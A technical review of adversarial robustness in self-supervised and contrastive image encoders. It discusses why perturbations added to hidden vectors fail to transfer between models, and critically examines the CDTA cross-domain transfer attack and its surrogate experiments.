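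The self-supervised networks were also less accurate on clean images, but Gupta and colleagues' experiments on video suggest that lower clean accuracy alone does not explain their vulnerability. On UCF101, a collection of short clips of human actions, a contrastive method called TCLR classified 75.5% of clean clips correctly, compared with 59.4% for supervised training. Under AutoAttack at 1/255, its accuracy fell to 4.0%, while the supervised network's fell to 12.6%.

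All these gaps appear under weak attacks. PGD with a budget of 8/255 reduced both the supervised and the self-supervised CIFAR-10 networks to 0.0% accuracy, so an attacker with direct access and an ordinary budget gains nothing from the extra fragility.

### Removing false negatives

If false negatives cause the weakness, training without them should reduce it, but they are hard to find without labels. Huynh and colleagues made several additional augmented copies of each image and looked for the negatives most similar to any of them. The additional copies help because a negative showing a dog's face, for example, may resemble another crop of the image more closely than the crop in use. On ImageNet, their method identified false negatives with about 40% accuracy. Treating the suspected false negatives as positives, instead of just dropping them, raised a linear classifier's clean accuracy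 from 66.4% to 68.2%, though the work did not aim to improve robustness.

Gupta and colleagues tested a simpler rule than Huynh and colleagues' method. They removed a negative if its similarity to the image exceeded a threshold, which they lowered from 0.99 to 0.7 during training as the embeddings became more reliable. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 from 13.7% to 19.3%, compared with 24.3% for supervised contrastive training. Their implementation of Huynh and colleagues' method reached only 14.7% under the same attack, but was more accurate on clean images (94.9% against 93.5%). Across four attack settings, the simpler rule closed between 58% and 72% of the gap to supervised contrastive training, measured by relative loss of accuracy.

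This comparison is the best evidence for the causal explanation, because it changes the suspected cause and leaves most of the training unchanged. But a similarity threshold also removes some similar-looking images of other classes, which weakens the repulsion between close neighbours in general. One could separate the two effects by using the labels to remove only actual false negatives in one run, and equally similar images of other classes in another. The published comparison doesn't do this, and it uses CIFAR-10, where false negatives are a hundred times as common as on ImageNet.

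### Methods without negative pairs

Several self-supervised methods never explicitly push images apart, so they offer another test. BYOL and DINO learn by self-distillation. SwAV divides images equally among clusters and trains the network to predict one copy's cluster from another copy of the same image. Gupta and colleagues compared published ImageNet encoders of these kinds with SimCLR and MoCo v3, a contrastive method that adds a slowly updated second encoder. They used ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The accuracies are again in per cent.

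| Architecture and training | Clean | AutoAttack, 0.25/255 | PGD, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, supervised | 76.7 | 16.2 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50, SimCLR | 69.0 | 4.4 | 0.2 |
| ResNet-50, SwAV | 75.3 | 10.8 | 0.2 |
| ResNet-50, BYOL | 74.6 | 17.3 | 1.9 |
| ViT-B, supervised | 81.1 | 47.0 | 27.5 |
| ViT-B, MoCo v3 | 76.7 | 27.9 | 2.4 |
| ViT-B, DINO | 78.0 | 51.5 | 14.1 |

A budget of 0.25/255 is a quarter of one brightness step. Saving the image in an ordinary file format would round the pixel values to whole steps and erase such a perturbation, so these figures measure sensitivity and not a practical threat.

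BYOL and DINO hold up well under AutoAttack, which fits the claim that negative pairs reduce robustness. SwAV's weakness is more informative because it has no negative pairs but still spreads the embeddings out by dividing them equally among clusters. Gupta and colleagues take its result as a sign that the spread matters and that negative pairs are just one way to produce it. This is plausible, but they infer the spread of these ImageNet encoders from the training methods. The published encoders also differ in augmentations, training time and auxiliary networks, any of which could affect robustness. DINO's lead over the supervised transformer appears only under AutoAttack. Under PGD, it trails slightly at 0.25/255 (58.0% to 59.6%) and by a wide margin at 1/255.

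### Newer measurements

*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) repeated the ImageNet comparison with more methods, all on ResNet-50. Under 40 steps of PGD at 0.25/255, MoCo v3, a contrastive method, kept an accuracy of 42.6%. It tied for first place with Barlow Twins and VICReg, which discourage redundancy between the numbers in an embedding and use no negative pairs. BYOL kept 39.8%, the supervised network 35.4%, SimCLR 26.8% and SwAV 26.7%. DINO, which also uses no negative pairs, came last at 25.9%.

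The order of MoCo v3 and DINO reverses on ViT-B, where DINO lost 42% of its accuracy and MoCo v3 lost 51%, averaged over all of Çağatan and colleagues' attacks. Gupta and colleagues had tested these two methods only on transformers, so part of the effect they attributed to negative pairs may have depended on the architecture.

The exact PGD figures deserve some caution. The 40-step attack did slightly less damage than a single step at the same budget (SimCLR kept 24.3% under the single step), which suggests the 40-step attack was poorly tuned. Gupta and colleagues' PGD had left SimCLR with only 10.9%. But the encoders fall into much the same groups under the single-step attack, with SimCLR, SwAV and DINO well below the rest.

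Çağatan and colleagues also compared three generations of MoCo, a contrastive method. The first lost 71% of its accuracy on average, the second 52% and the third 46%. They attribute the improvement mainly to the nonlinear projection head added in the second version and the prediction head added in the third, though batch size and augmentations also changed. All three versions use negative pairs, so negative pairs alone do not determine how fragile an encoder will be.

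They found no meaningful correlation between robustness and either between-class or within-class distances on CIFAR-10 across the encoders, which is even stronger evidence against the distance argument. For linear classifiers on frozen encoders, a better predictor was the ratio of how far a one-step attack turned the classifier's output to how far it turned the embedding. On CIFAR-10 this ratio was 3.1 for SwAV, which lost 79% of its accuracy, and 1.5 for SimCLR, which lost 58%. A classifier can thus fail after a modest movement of the embedding, so its accuracy under attack is a poor measure of how easily an attacker can move the embedding.

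A contrastively trained encoder can be more robust than a supervised one once the whole encoder is retrained with labels. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting*, Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) used PGD at 0.5/255 to attack ViT-B encoders retrained this way. MoCo v3, which is contrastive, had 32.1% accuracy under attack, compared with 26.2% for a purely supervised network. A masked autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing hidden patches of an image, had 14.3%. It uses no negative pairs, so they can't explain its weakness. Huang and colleagues attribute the weakness to reconstructing raw pixels, which makes the network depend on fine detail, and suggest that strong augmentations helped MoCo v3.

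Like-for-like tests under gradient-based attacks are harder to find for the large encoders now in wide use. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models and found an average attack success rate of 27.9% for contrastive models, 28.4% for other self-supervised models and 34.3% for supervised ones. The contrastive models were CLIP and SigLIP models, which learn to match images with text. The attacks were overlaid masks, random colour changes, corruptions and changes of style, none of them computed from a model's gradients. Model size also predicted robustness far better than training method did, and the supervised group contained several small networks. *DINOv3* (2025) reports the best resistance to common image corruptions among the encoders it compares, but this is a different property from resistance to an attacker.

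Small gradient-based perturbations still severely degrade the performance of such encoders. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a language model that receives images through a standard CLIP encoder scored an average of 100.3 for captioning clean images and 9.6 under attack at 4/255. This comparison doesn't include a supervised encoder, so it can't show that contrastive training is the cause. Kowalczuk and colleagues' attacks on DINO showed that self-distilled encoders are no more robust at ordinary perturbation budgets.

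### A fragile target need not be a good surrogate

A quirk found in only one encoder could make that encoder very fragile without helping an attacker fool other models. This may be true of SimCLR, since Li and colleagues found poor transfer between contrastive and supervised networks.

Adversarially trained networks resist direct attacks far better than ordinary networks do, yet they are also better surrogates. Awad and colleagues found that this holds even against ordinary targets, which kept an average accuracy of 26.6% on examples from adversarially trained surrogates and 32.9% on examples from ordinary ones. Something other than fragility must therefore help a surrogate. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) suggests that one small network gave the strongest transfer in its tests because its loss had low curvature around each image, meaning that the gradient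 changes little from one point to the next.

Rando, Naimi and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO*, compared a DINO ViT-B with a supervised one, both as targets and as surrogates. They found no significant overall difference in robustness. Under PGD with a budget of 0.001, about a quarter of a brightness step, DINO kept 56.8% accuracy and the supervised network 47.7%. With a budget of 0.03, both fell below 1%. The two encoders differed more as surrogates. Examples made with the larger budget on the supervised transformer lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.7% on clean images to 59.7%, while those made on DINO lowered it to 48.5%. The researchers attacked both transformers through a classifier's loss, so DINO's advantage as a surrogate does not come from moving embeddings directly.

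## Why a perturbation added to a hidden vector does not carry over to other models

The vector added in a representation-space attack usually has little effect on other models, even those that give the same answer as the attacked model for every image. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues proved this for a simple case and tested it on image classifiers.

### Two networks that compute the same function

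Take a network that turns an image x into a representation φ(x) of H numbers and reads off its answer with weights w:

f(x) = w · φ(x).

Choose any invertible H-by-H matrix Q, and build a second network with the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw. Its answer is

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · (QQ⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x).

The first step moves Q from one side of the dot product to the other, which removes the transpose. In the second step, Q and Q⁻¹ cancel. The two networks therefore give the same output for every image, although their hidden vectors may look nothing alike.

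Suppose the attacker changes the image by d. The second network gives

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x + d)) = w · φ(x + d),

which is exactly what the first network gives, so the damage is equal. This holds for any φ, however deep or nonlinear. If the attacker instead adds d to the representation, the first network gives w · φ(x) + w · d, but the second gives

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x) + d) = w · φ(x) + w · (Qd).

The damage is the same only if w · (Qd) = w · d.

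For example, suppose the first network has weights w = (2, 1) and representation φ(x) = (3, −1), so its answer, w·φ(x), is 5. Rotating both vectors a quarter turn clockwise gives a second network with weights (1, −2) and representation (−1, −3), whose answer is also 5. Adding (−2, −1) to the first representation lowers that network's answer to 0, but adding the same vector to the second representation leaves the answer at 5. A change to the pixels that moves the first representation by (−2, −1), however, moves the second by (−1, 2), and both answers fall to 0.

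The same freedom exists inside deeper networks. Murphy and Brostow (2026) point out in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* that one can apply an invertible matrix to the hidden vectors at any layer of a transformer and build its inverse into the following layers without changing what the network computes.

### How much damage survives a random rotation

To find out how far w · (Qd) typically falls short of w · d, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues let Q be a random rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, with all orientations equally likely. An attacker with an L2 budget of ε does most damage to the first network by adding a vector of length ε in the direction of w. The transfer ratio R is the damage to the second network divided by the damage to the first:

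R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖².

A rotation preserves length, so R is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. Since Qw is equally likely to point in any direction, R has the same distribution as one coordinate of a random unit vector. Its mean is 0, because each value is as likely as its negative. The squares of all H coordinates add up to 1 and have the same average, so each averages 1/H, which is the variance of R.

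SimCLR's projection head outputs 128 numbers, so H = 128 and the average of |R| is about √(2/(πH)), or 0.07. An attack would typically keep about 7% of its strength, and half the time it would push the answer the wrong way. For the 2,048 numbers in a ResNet-50 embedding, the average is only 0.018. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues also prove that the chance of |R| reaching t is at most 2·exp(−(H − 1)t²/2). For H = 128 and t = 0.5, this bound is about 3 in 10 million, and an intermediate step in their proof gives a tighter bound of about 2 in 100 million.

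These figures assume that Q is random and unrelated to w. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a random rotation. But most networks apply a nonlinear function to each hidden number separately, which restricts how they can differ. Training the same architecture again could produce a copy with its hidden units in a different order, but generally not one with its hidden space rotated by an arbitrary angle.

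Reordering is nearly as bad for the attacker. If the weights in w average zero, a random reordering gives R a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/(H − 1). If the weights mostly share a sign, some of the damage carries over. For example, the mean of R is 0.25 for weights with an average of 0.5 and a root-mean-square of 1. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues raise the possibility that a defender could permute a model's weights to block such attacks.

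### Ten networks with different random seeds

For the image experiment, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, varying only the random seed. They used universal attacks, in which a single perturbation has to work on many images. Some perturbations changed the input and others changed the activations at layer 1, 5, 7 or 9.

Input perturbations fooled the other networks about as often as the network used to make them, or slightly less often. Hidden-layer perturbations could fool their own network just as well, but they were ineffective on the others, except partly at layer 1.

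The exception may arise because convolutional layers preserve the layout of the image, though this is a guess. Two networks may order their channels differently, but in both, the activations for the top left corner of the image are in the same place. A perturbation that works mainly through its position in the image could therefore still work when the channels are in a different order. This would apply most to the early layers, which have the most positions and the fewest channels.

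The failure at the later layers doesn't show that the ten networks had learned different things. According to *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), Csiszárik and colleagues found in 2021 that a rotation could align the later layers of convolutional networks with different random initialisations as accurately as a general linear map. The ten networks may also have been related by rotations, in which case rotating a perturbation before adding it to another network might have restored some of its effect.

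Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues report that in language and vision-language models, too, attacks on hidden vectors transferred when the models' representations were geometrically aligned, meaning that the same input produced similar vectors in both. (This is unrelated to the alignment of positive pairs in contrastive training.) They called such alignment one sufficient condition for transfer, possibly among others. The version presented at the 2026 ICLR conference, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, replaces the CIFAR-10 classifiers with ImageNet classifiers and again finds that attacks on their representations fail to transfer. It calls alignment "the deciding mechanism", which goes a little beyond the evidence, because restoring transfer by aligning two models shows that alignment is sufficient, not that it is necessary.

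### What the result does not rule out

The result applies only when the attacker copies a vector from inside one model into another. An embedding-level attack uses a model's hidden vectors only to decide which pixels to change, and the target model then computes its own representation of the altered image. If the map Q between two encoders is a rotation, the attacker's task is the same for both, because a rotation leaves the distance between any two embeddings unchanged. If Q also stretches the space, the two encoders may lead the attacker to different images, but in the derivation above each image does equal damage to both networks.

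A latent-code attack can still transfer to other models because the attacker decodes the altered code into an image before giving it to the target model. The change to the code is still tied to its decoder, and it would not carry over if added to the codes of an unrelated decoder.

Altered images may still fail to transfer to other models. The proof that the damage is equal assumes that both networks compute exactly the same function, which separately trained models don't. Stevinson and colleagues and Li and colleagues both found cases where attacks on the input transferred poorly.

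The ICLR version argues that images given to vision-language models act like attacks on a representation, because each model passes them to its language component through its own learned projector. The language components then receive unrelated vectors from the same altered image. This may well explain some failures of transfer, but it is only analogous to the theorem and does not follow from it, because two models that computed the same function would still respond identically to the image, whatever their projectors did.

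### Could separately trained contrastive encoders be an exception?

Contrastive training does not make two encoders orient their embeddings the same way. The loss depends only on dot products between embeddings, and rotating all the embeddings together leaves every dot product unchanged. Even under the ideal conditions of Zimmermann and colleagues' theorem, each encoder recovers the latent variables only up to a rotation, which can differ between encoders. A perturbation copied unchanged from one encoder to another should therefore have little effect.

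But the theorem also implies that a single rotation Q would relate the two embedding spaces. An attacker who knew Q could add Q⁻¹d to the second representation instead of d. The damage would then be w · (QQ⁻¹d) = w · d, the same as in the first model.

In *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026) looked for such a rotation between contrastive encoders trained on images and text. They compared two CLIP models trained on different data, a CLIP model with SigLIP, and a CLIP model with FLAVA. They gave both models in each pair the same photographs of pets, subtracted each model's average embedding, and calculated the rotation that brought matching embeddings closest together. The average cosine between the two embeddings of a photograph was near zero before the rotation and about 0.8 to 0.9 after it.

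A few images were enough to fit the rotation. For CLIP and FLAVA, photographs of 10 to 15 pet breeds gave nearly the full benefit, including on breeds left out of the fit. A rotation fitted to pets also worked on Caltech-101, a dataset of photographs of many kinds of objects.

If attack vectors matched as well as the embeddings of photographs do, a rotated attack would keep 80% to 90% of its effect. This estimate is probably too high. Gupta, Kansal and colleagues fitted the rotation to unaltered photographs, which provide little information about directions in which natural images hardly vary, and an attack might rely on those directions. They also studied models trained with captions, and SimCLR-style encoders trained on crops of single images might match less well.

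Murphy and Brostow came closer to testing an attack, though on classifiers and language models. For each word or image class, they computed the hidden vector that most increased a model's tendency to predict it. They fitted a rotation to some of these vectors and used it to map others into a second model. Between language models, the rotated vectors had 92% of the effect achieved with the best unrestricted linear map.

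They also tested 19 vision transformers trained only to classify ImageNet photographs. They fitted a rotation on just under 600 class names, then used it to carry over a language model's vector for a class not included in the fit. Adding the rotated vector to the transformer's hidden vectors raised that class's score above almost all others.

These experiments show that a hidden vector can keep its effect in an independently trained model. However, the vectors added to the vision transformers were as long as a typical hidden vector, so they were not small perturbations. Murphy and Brostow also needed the weights of both models to fit the rotation, and an attacker with the target's weights could compute an attack on it directly.

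Matching embeddings, as Gupta, Kansal and colleagues did, requires only the two models' outputs for the same images. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves that in an idealised setting k suitable pairs of embeddings determine a rotation in k dimensions, so 128 images would be enough for a 128-dimensional space. The attacker would still need a way to insert a vector into the target model, which an ordinary image classifier doesn't offer.

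Balestriero and LeCun also prove when such a rotation exists for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), encoders that learn to match the embeddings of positive pairs while an added term keeps the embeddings from collapsing to a point. Separately trained JEPAs agree up to a rotation if their positive pairs come from the same distribution and the best solution is unique up to rotation. They prove this uniqueness for a squared-distance loss that forces the embeddings to have equal variance in all directions, but SimCLR uses a different loss.

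Two crops of one photograph are what Balestriero and LeCun call "bad views", because they share details such as viewpoint and lighting. An image encoder trained on such pairs may devote dimensions to these details, and a text encoder can't match those dimensions. This matters less for two image encoders trained with the same augmentations, since both could record the same details. If the augmentations differ, the theory allows some misalignment, and Balestriero and LeCun give an upper bound on it.

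Trained encoders do not always show the predicted rotation. *DuoJEPA* (Gokmen, Klusty and colleagues, 2026) trained pairs of encoders on chest X-rays and their written reports, and on optical and radar satellite images. When an extra objective taught each encoder to translate its embeddings into the other's space, the learned translation of the summary embedding was close to a rotation plus a change of scale. In a control without that objective, a rotation aligned the two spaces much less closely. Gokmen and colleagues conclude that joint training probably created most of the relationship. The two encoders in each pair received different kinds of data, so this is only indirect evidence about two encoders trained on photographs.

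Researchers also disagree about how much geometry independently trained models share. A common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities among a set of inputs in one model with those among the same inputs in another. It ignores rotations, so a high score doesn't mean that a vector can be moved unchanged from one model to the other. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that CKA can be high even for unrelated representations if they have many dimensions compared with the number of inputs. Searching many pairs of layers for the best match inflates the score further. After they corrected for both effects, the apparent convergence of vision and language models on a common overall geometry largely disappeared, but the models still agreed to a significant extent on which inputs were close neighbours.

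Shared neighbours would not be enough for an attacker, because two spaces can have the same neighbours and still differ in distances and directions. But Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction can hide a real trend when it is applied to the best match over many layers. When they compared fixed layers, the trend in CKA with model size kept the same direction after correction, so they consider overall convergence an open question.

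A result from Shi and colleagues applies more directly to contrastive learning. In a simplified mathematical model, two learners with different contrastive losses agreed on the order of distances between inputs when the samples were large, but not on the distances themselves, so no single rotation could map one space exactly onto the other. Some of the theory's predictions failed on trained networks that did not meet its assumptions, so the result gives reason for caution about SimCLR and its relatives but does not firmly predict how they behave.

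A perturbation may be more likely to carry over between encoders that started from the same weights. In *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Luthra, Mishra and Galanti (2025) trained SimCLR-style ResNet-50 encoders alongside versions that used labels to remove false negatives. Both versions started from the same weights and were trained with the same batches and augmentations. Their weights drifted apart, but their representations remained similar by CKA. In one comparison, the weight vectors were 85.7 degrees apart, while the vectors representing a class were only 27.8 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.88. The paper's guarantee that the representations stay similar weakens quickly at low temperatures because it contains a factor of exp(2/τ), which is 55 at a temperature of 0.5 and 485 million at 0.1.

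Few attackers will face a target trained on the same sequence of batches as their own encoder. A target fine-tuned from a public encoder is more realistic. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues found that attacks on hidden vectors transferred between fine-tuned variants of one language model. If image encoders behave similarly, a perturbation computed on the public encoder might work without rotation on models fine-tuned from it.

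## Attacking unseen image domains with a self-supervised encoder: CDTA

An attacker often can't tell which public encoder, if any, the target's owner started from. In *CDTA* (2023), Li, Wu and colleagues studied a harder case, in which the attacker also has no access to the target's training data, classes or architecture. Their cross-domain transfer-based attack (CDTA) trains an encoder on ImageNet without labels and uses it to alter images from other datasets. It beat earlier methods on most targets, but their comparison of surrogates suggests that label-free training alone was not the reason.

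### Four domains and 16 targets

Much research on transfer attacks assumes that the attacker lacks only the target's weights and architecture, and can train a surrogate on the same data. Li, Wu and colleagues call this the cross-architecture setting. In their relaxed cross-domain setting, the attacker has a small part of the target's data or labels. CDTA is meant for the strict cross-domain setting, where the attacker has only the image to be altered and a surrogate trained on other data.

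The targets classify comic books (86 classes), flowers (102), birds (400) and food (101). For each domain, Li, Wu and colleagues trained four convolutional networks: a ResNet-34, a DenseNet-161, an Inception-v3 and a VGG-16. They started from random weights because targets initialized with ImageNet weights could have inherited features from the attacker's own data. The surrogate's training data still overlaps with some of these domains, since ImageNet's 1,000 classes include dozens of bird species and a number of dishes.

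### Training the encoder

Li, Wu and colleagues trained their encoder without labels because a classifier may overfit to its training classes, which would make its features less relevant to other domains. But the encoder's own training task, matching augmented copies of an image, also introduces biases.

CDTA's encoder is a ResNet-50 trained with a modified form of SimSiam, a self-distillation method. SimSiam makes two augmented copies of an image, x₁ and x₂, and the encoder h turns them into embeddings y₁ and y₂. A small additional network, the predictor p, then tries to predict each embedding from the other, giving z₁ = p(y₁) and z₂ = p(y₂). Training maximises

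½ [ cos(z₁, y₂) + cos(z₂, y₁) ],

treating y₁ and y₂ as constants wherever they serve as the thing to be predicted. Without that precaution, training tends to collapse and the encoder gives every image the same embedding. Although the paper's title speaks of contrastive learning, nothing in this objective pushes different images apart.

Li, Wu and colleagues made two changes to SimSiam. They removed augmentations closely tied to colour, such as random conversion to greyscale, and kept random crops, flips and blur. They also placed a low-pass filter in front of the encoder. The filter converts an image into spatial frequencies, discards the high ones, which carry fine detail, and converts the rest back into an image. They removed the filter after training, so during an attack the encoder receives sharp images even though it was trained only on filtered ones. They did not test whether this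 mismatch helps or hurts.

### The attack objective

The attacker looks for a change d that maximises

Σₗ ‖hₗ(x + d) − hₗ(x)‖₂ / ‖hₗ(x)‖₂ − cos( h(x), h(x + d) ),

where hₗ gives the activations at layer l. The sum measures how far the attack moves each chosen layer relative to the original length of its activations, which keeps layers with large activations from dominating. The last term rewards turning the final embedding away from its original direction. Li, Wu and colleagues chose the outputs of the first three of the network's four groups of layers, along with its final output. They took the sum from an earlier attack and dropped another of its terms, which needed labels and a separate small network for every class.

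CDTA is therefore only partly an embedding-level attack. If it moves the features at each of three intermediate layers by a distance equal to their original length, those layers add 3 to the objective. The cosine term can add at most 2, and only if the embedding ends up pointing in the opposite direction. Li, Wu and colleagues did not run the attack on the final embedding alone, so their results can't show how much of the transfer comes from the embedding space.

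The search is a variant of PGD:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · G ∗ sign(∇L(T(xₜ))) ).

Here L is the objective above, and T randomly crops, pads and resizes the image at every step so that the perturbation doesn't depend on exact positions. G is a Gaussian blur over 15 by 15 pixels, which CDTA applies after taking the sign of the gradient. Earlier attacks blurred the gradient before taking its sign, which still lets every pixel move by the full step. In CDTA, a pixel moves by nearly the full step only where the gradient has the same sign throughout the neighbourhood, and hardly moves where the signs alternate from pixel to pixel, so the perturbation is smooth. The attack takes 30 steps of size 4 within an L-infinity budget of 16/255, twice the common 8/255.

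### Results against earlier attacks

Li, Wu and colleagues attacked each target with 500 randomly chosen test images and repeated this six times with different images. CDTA had the highest success rate on 14 of the 16 targets. Averaged over the four targets in each domain, it succeeded on 83.8% of comics, 27.8% of flowers, 81.6% of birds and 94.2% of food images. CDA, the best earlier method in every domain, achieved 74.4%, 21.3%, 57.4% and 88.5%. CDA trains a generator, a network that produces a perturbation for any image in a single pass. According to *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, the attacker trains the generator in one domain, such as paintings or cartoons, and uses it in another.

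CDA did slightly better than CDTA on the ResNet-34 for flowers (17.3% to 15.8%). On the VGG-16 for food, CDTA reached 94.6%, compared with 96.2% for a version of *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, a generator trained on ImageNet to disrupt low-level features.

The comparison somewhat favours CDTA. Li, Wu and colleagues tested different numbers and sizes of steps for it on these same 16 targets and picked values with good success rates across the domains, which an attacker in the strict setting could not do. They simply fixed the settings for several of the other methods, in one case explicitly following the original paper. More steps did not always help CDTA, and could reduce transfer for the Inception-v3 on comics and food.

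Li, Wu and colleagues count every wrong prediction as a success and don't report the target models' accuracy on unaltered images, so some successes may be ordinary mistakes. There can't have been many on flowers, where the weakest attack had a success rate of only about 6%, but there could have been many on food, where every attack reached at least 36%. Ordinary mistakes would inflate the scores of all attacks on the same target about equally, so they matter less for comparisons between attacks.

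Comparing two of the older methods, DIM and TI-DIM, hints at how much smoothness matters. Both attack the classification loss of a supervised ResNet-50 and use random transformations of the image, but TI-DIM also blurs the gradient. TI-DIM's average success rate was 70.3% on comics, against 38.5% for DIM, and 49.5% on birds, against 22.3%. It was about 23 points higher than DIM's on food and two points lower on flowers. The two methods also used different step sizes, but blurring probably accounts for most of the gap, and it requires no change to the surrogate.

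### Replacing the surrogate

Li, Wu and colleagues then compared a supervised ImageNet classifier, an encoder trained with ordinary SimSiam, and CDTA's encoder as surrogates, apparently with the rest of the attack unchanged. The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over the four targets in each domain.

| Target domain | Supervised classifier | Ordinary SimSiam | CDTA's encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
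| Comics | 66.6 | 26.1 | 83.8 |
| Flowers | 11.3 | 6.7 | 27.8 |
| Birds | 64.8 | 17.8 | 81.6 |
| Food | 79.5 | 40.9 | 94.2 |

The ordinary SimSiam encoder did worse than the supervised classifier on all 16 targets, usually by a wide margin. For example, the success rate against the ResNet-34 for comics was 25.3% with SimSiam, 70.2% with the supervised classifier and 86.0% with CDTA's encoder.

This is strong evidence against the idea that learning without labels makes an encoder a good surrogate, because ordinary SimSiam learned without labels too. CDTA's encoder must be effective because of the changes to its training, which raised the average over all 16 targets from 23% to 72%.

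The attack procedure doesn't explain CDTA's lead either. It averaged 56% over all targets when run on the supervised classifier, not much more than the 52% TI-DIM achieved with a network of the same type. So the encoder does matter, but Li, Wu and colleagues never tested the weaker colour augmentation and the low-pass filter separately, and either could account for most of the improvement.

The paper also omits the most informative control, a supervised classifier trained behind the same low-pass filter. Label-free training would be irrelevant if that classifier matched CDTA's encoder, but the original argument for dropping the labels would look much better if it fell well short. The standard deviations, mostly between one and three points, don't measure how much the results would change after retraining the encoders, because the repeats varied only the images and the attack's starting point.

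Other self-distilled encoders may behave differently from SimSiam. DINO was a better surrogate than a supervised transformer in Rando and colleagues' experiment. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) reports cross-domain gains with transformer encoders on some datasets, but not on CIFAR.

### Is shape and texture bias the reason?

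Li, Wu and colleagues argue that SimSiam fails because strong augmentations leave an encoder with unbalanced preferences for shape and texture, and that weakening the texture-related augmentations restores the balance. They did not measure either preference in any of their surrogates.

Other researchers have measured it, using pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a knife with elephant skin. Of the pictures a network classifies correctly by shape or texture, the share it classifies by shape is its shape bias. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a shape bias of 19.5% for a supervised ResNet-50 trained with random crops. Adding colour distortion raised it to 25.8%, and adding blur instead raised it to 25.2%.

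If the same holds without labels, CDTA's weaker colour distortion should make the encoder rely more on texture, while its filter, which removes fine detail, should make the encoder rely more on shape. Together, the two changes could increase its reliance on either one.

The supervised classifier is also hard to reconcile with the balance argument. It goes by texture four times out of five, which is far from balanced, yet it was a much better surrogate than SimSiam. Related self-supervised encoders don't seem to be less balanced. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020) reports a strong texture bias in most of them, but SimCLR chose texture only 58% to 61% of the time, about as often as a supervised Inception-v3. *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (2021) found that self-supervised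 methods generally had more shape bias than a supervised baseline, with SwAV as the exception. Neither result covers SimSiam directly, but if it resembles these methods, it was closer to balance than the supervised classifier and still transferred worse.

A simpler possibility is that a surrogate works best when it relies on the same features as the target. Bird and flower classifiers probably rely heavily on colour. If so, making the encoder sensitive to colour again would help whether or not the result was balanced.

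Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) offer a more general account in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, relating transfer to gradient similarity and smoothness. Gradient similarity is the cosine between the loss gradients of the surrogate and the target for the same image, and smoothness is how slowly the surrogate's gradient changes as the image changes. They trained supervised surrogates with four common techniques: Mixup and CutMix, which combine two images; Cutout, which blanks out a patch; and label smoothing, which softens the labels. All four reduced gradient similarity and made transfer worse, and stronger versions generally reduced the similarity further. They suspect that training on altered data makes the gradients diverge.

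This is consistent with the benefit of milder colour augmentation, although CDTA removed none of the four techniques. It is less consistent with the benefit of the low-pass filter, because filtering also alters the data. Perhaps the filter makes up for this by making the encoder smoother. There is also no agreement on which frequencies matter for an attack. CDTA keeps the low ones, on the assumption that they carry structure and meaning, whereas *FACL-Attack* (2024), a later cross-domain attack with a contrastive loss, treats both low and high frequencies as domain-specific and randomises them during training.

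### Surrogates trained on 20 images

Label-free surrogates had already shown some promise with scarce data. In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, Li, Guo and Chen (2020) considered an attacker who can neither query the target nor obtain its training set, but can collect up to 20 images from the same problem domain. This is the relaxed setting, so Li, Wu and colleagues left the method out of their comparison.

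For each attack, Li, Guo and Chen trained a small auto-encoder, an encoder and decoder that together turn one image into another. One version learned to restore rotated images to their upright position, and another to reassemble images cut into four shuffled tiles. A third version used labeled images from two classes and learned to turn every image of a class into the same picture, the prototype of that class. The attack then pushed the output away from the correct picture and towards pictures of the other class. Its loss is a softmax over distances, much like a contrastive loss with decoded images in place of embeddings, but they trained the auto-encoder without a contrastive loss.

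They tested 5,000 altered ImageNet images on eight supervised classifiers, which averaged 87.6% accuracy on the unaltered images. With an L-infinity budget of 0.1 (about 25/255), the average accuracy under attack was as follows.

| Surrogate | Training images | Labels | Targets' accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 20 | yes | 81.3 |
| Plain auto-encoder | 20 | no | 57.8 |
| Tile auto-encoder | 20 | no | 46.0 |
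| Rotation auto-encoder | 20 | no | 45.4 |
| Prototype auto-encoder, 20 decoders | 20 | yes | 31.3 |
| Pre-trained ResNet-50 | 1.2 million | yes | 36.3 |

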